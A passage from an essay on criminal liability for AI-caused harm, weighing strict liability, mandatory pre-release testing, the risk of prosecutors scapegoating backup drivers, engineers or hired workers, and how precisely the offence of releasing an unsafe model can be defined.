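Strict criminal liability, which requires no proof of fault, is the easiest of these proposals to attack. Slabe rejects it because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express. In the online discussion *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, one participant accepted that a dog's owner should pay for a bite but called it "frankly deranged" to treat the owner as the biter. That is a fair objection to blaming people for an AI system's crimes when they took reasonable care, but it does not apply to an executive who read about a specific danger and left out a cheap safeguard.

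Ramakrishnan (2026) argues more generally that liability after the event is inadequate by itself, and in some ways perverse, because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models. Ramakrishnan wants the government or neutral experts to make sure beforehand that developers investigate properly. If ignoring a bad test result were an offence, a developer could avoid committing it by not running the test. Lawmakers would have to require the test as well, and somebody independent would have to check that the company had run it properly.

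Prosecutors may also blame whoever is easiest to convict. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, they found no basis for charging the company and instead charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. Krook describes a newer form of this problem involving AI agents, which can now hire people online to do physical jobs. If nobody can identify the user behind a crime, the hired person may be the only one the police can find. At an AI developer, the easiest person to convict might be the engineer who signed the release form. Naming a responsible senior executive in advance would reduce this danger, but that executive could also become a scapegoat if they had no real power to delay a release.

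The conduct is difficult to define. An offence of releasing an "unsafe" model would give executives very little guidance, and courts would decide what it meant after a disaster, when hindsight is strongest. A ban on running a model without a specified filter is much clearer, but it would not cover dangers that lawmakers had not thought of. A regulator could keep the list of required safeguards up to date. Japan's transport ministry did update its ATS rules, but only after the derailment.
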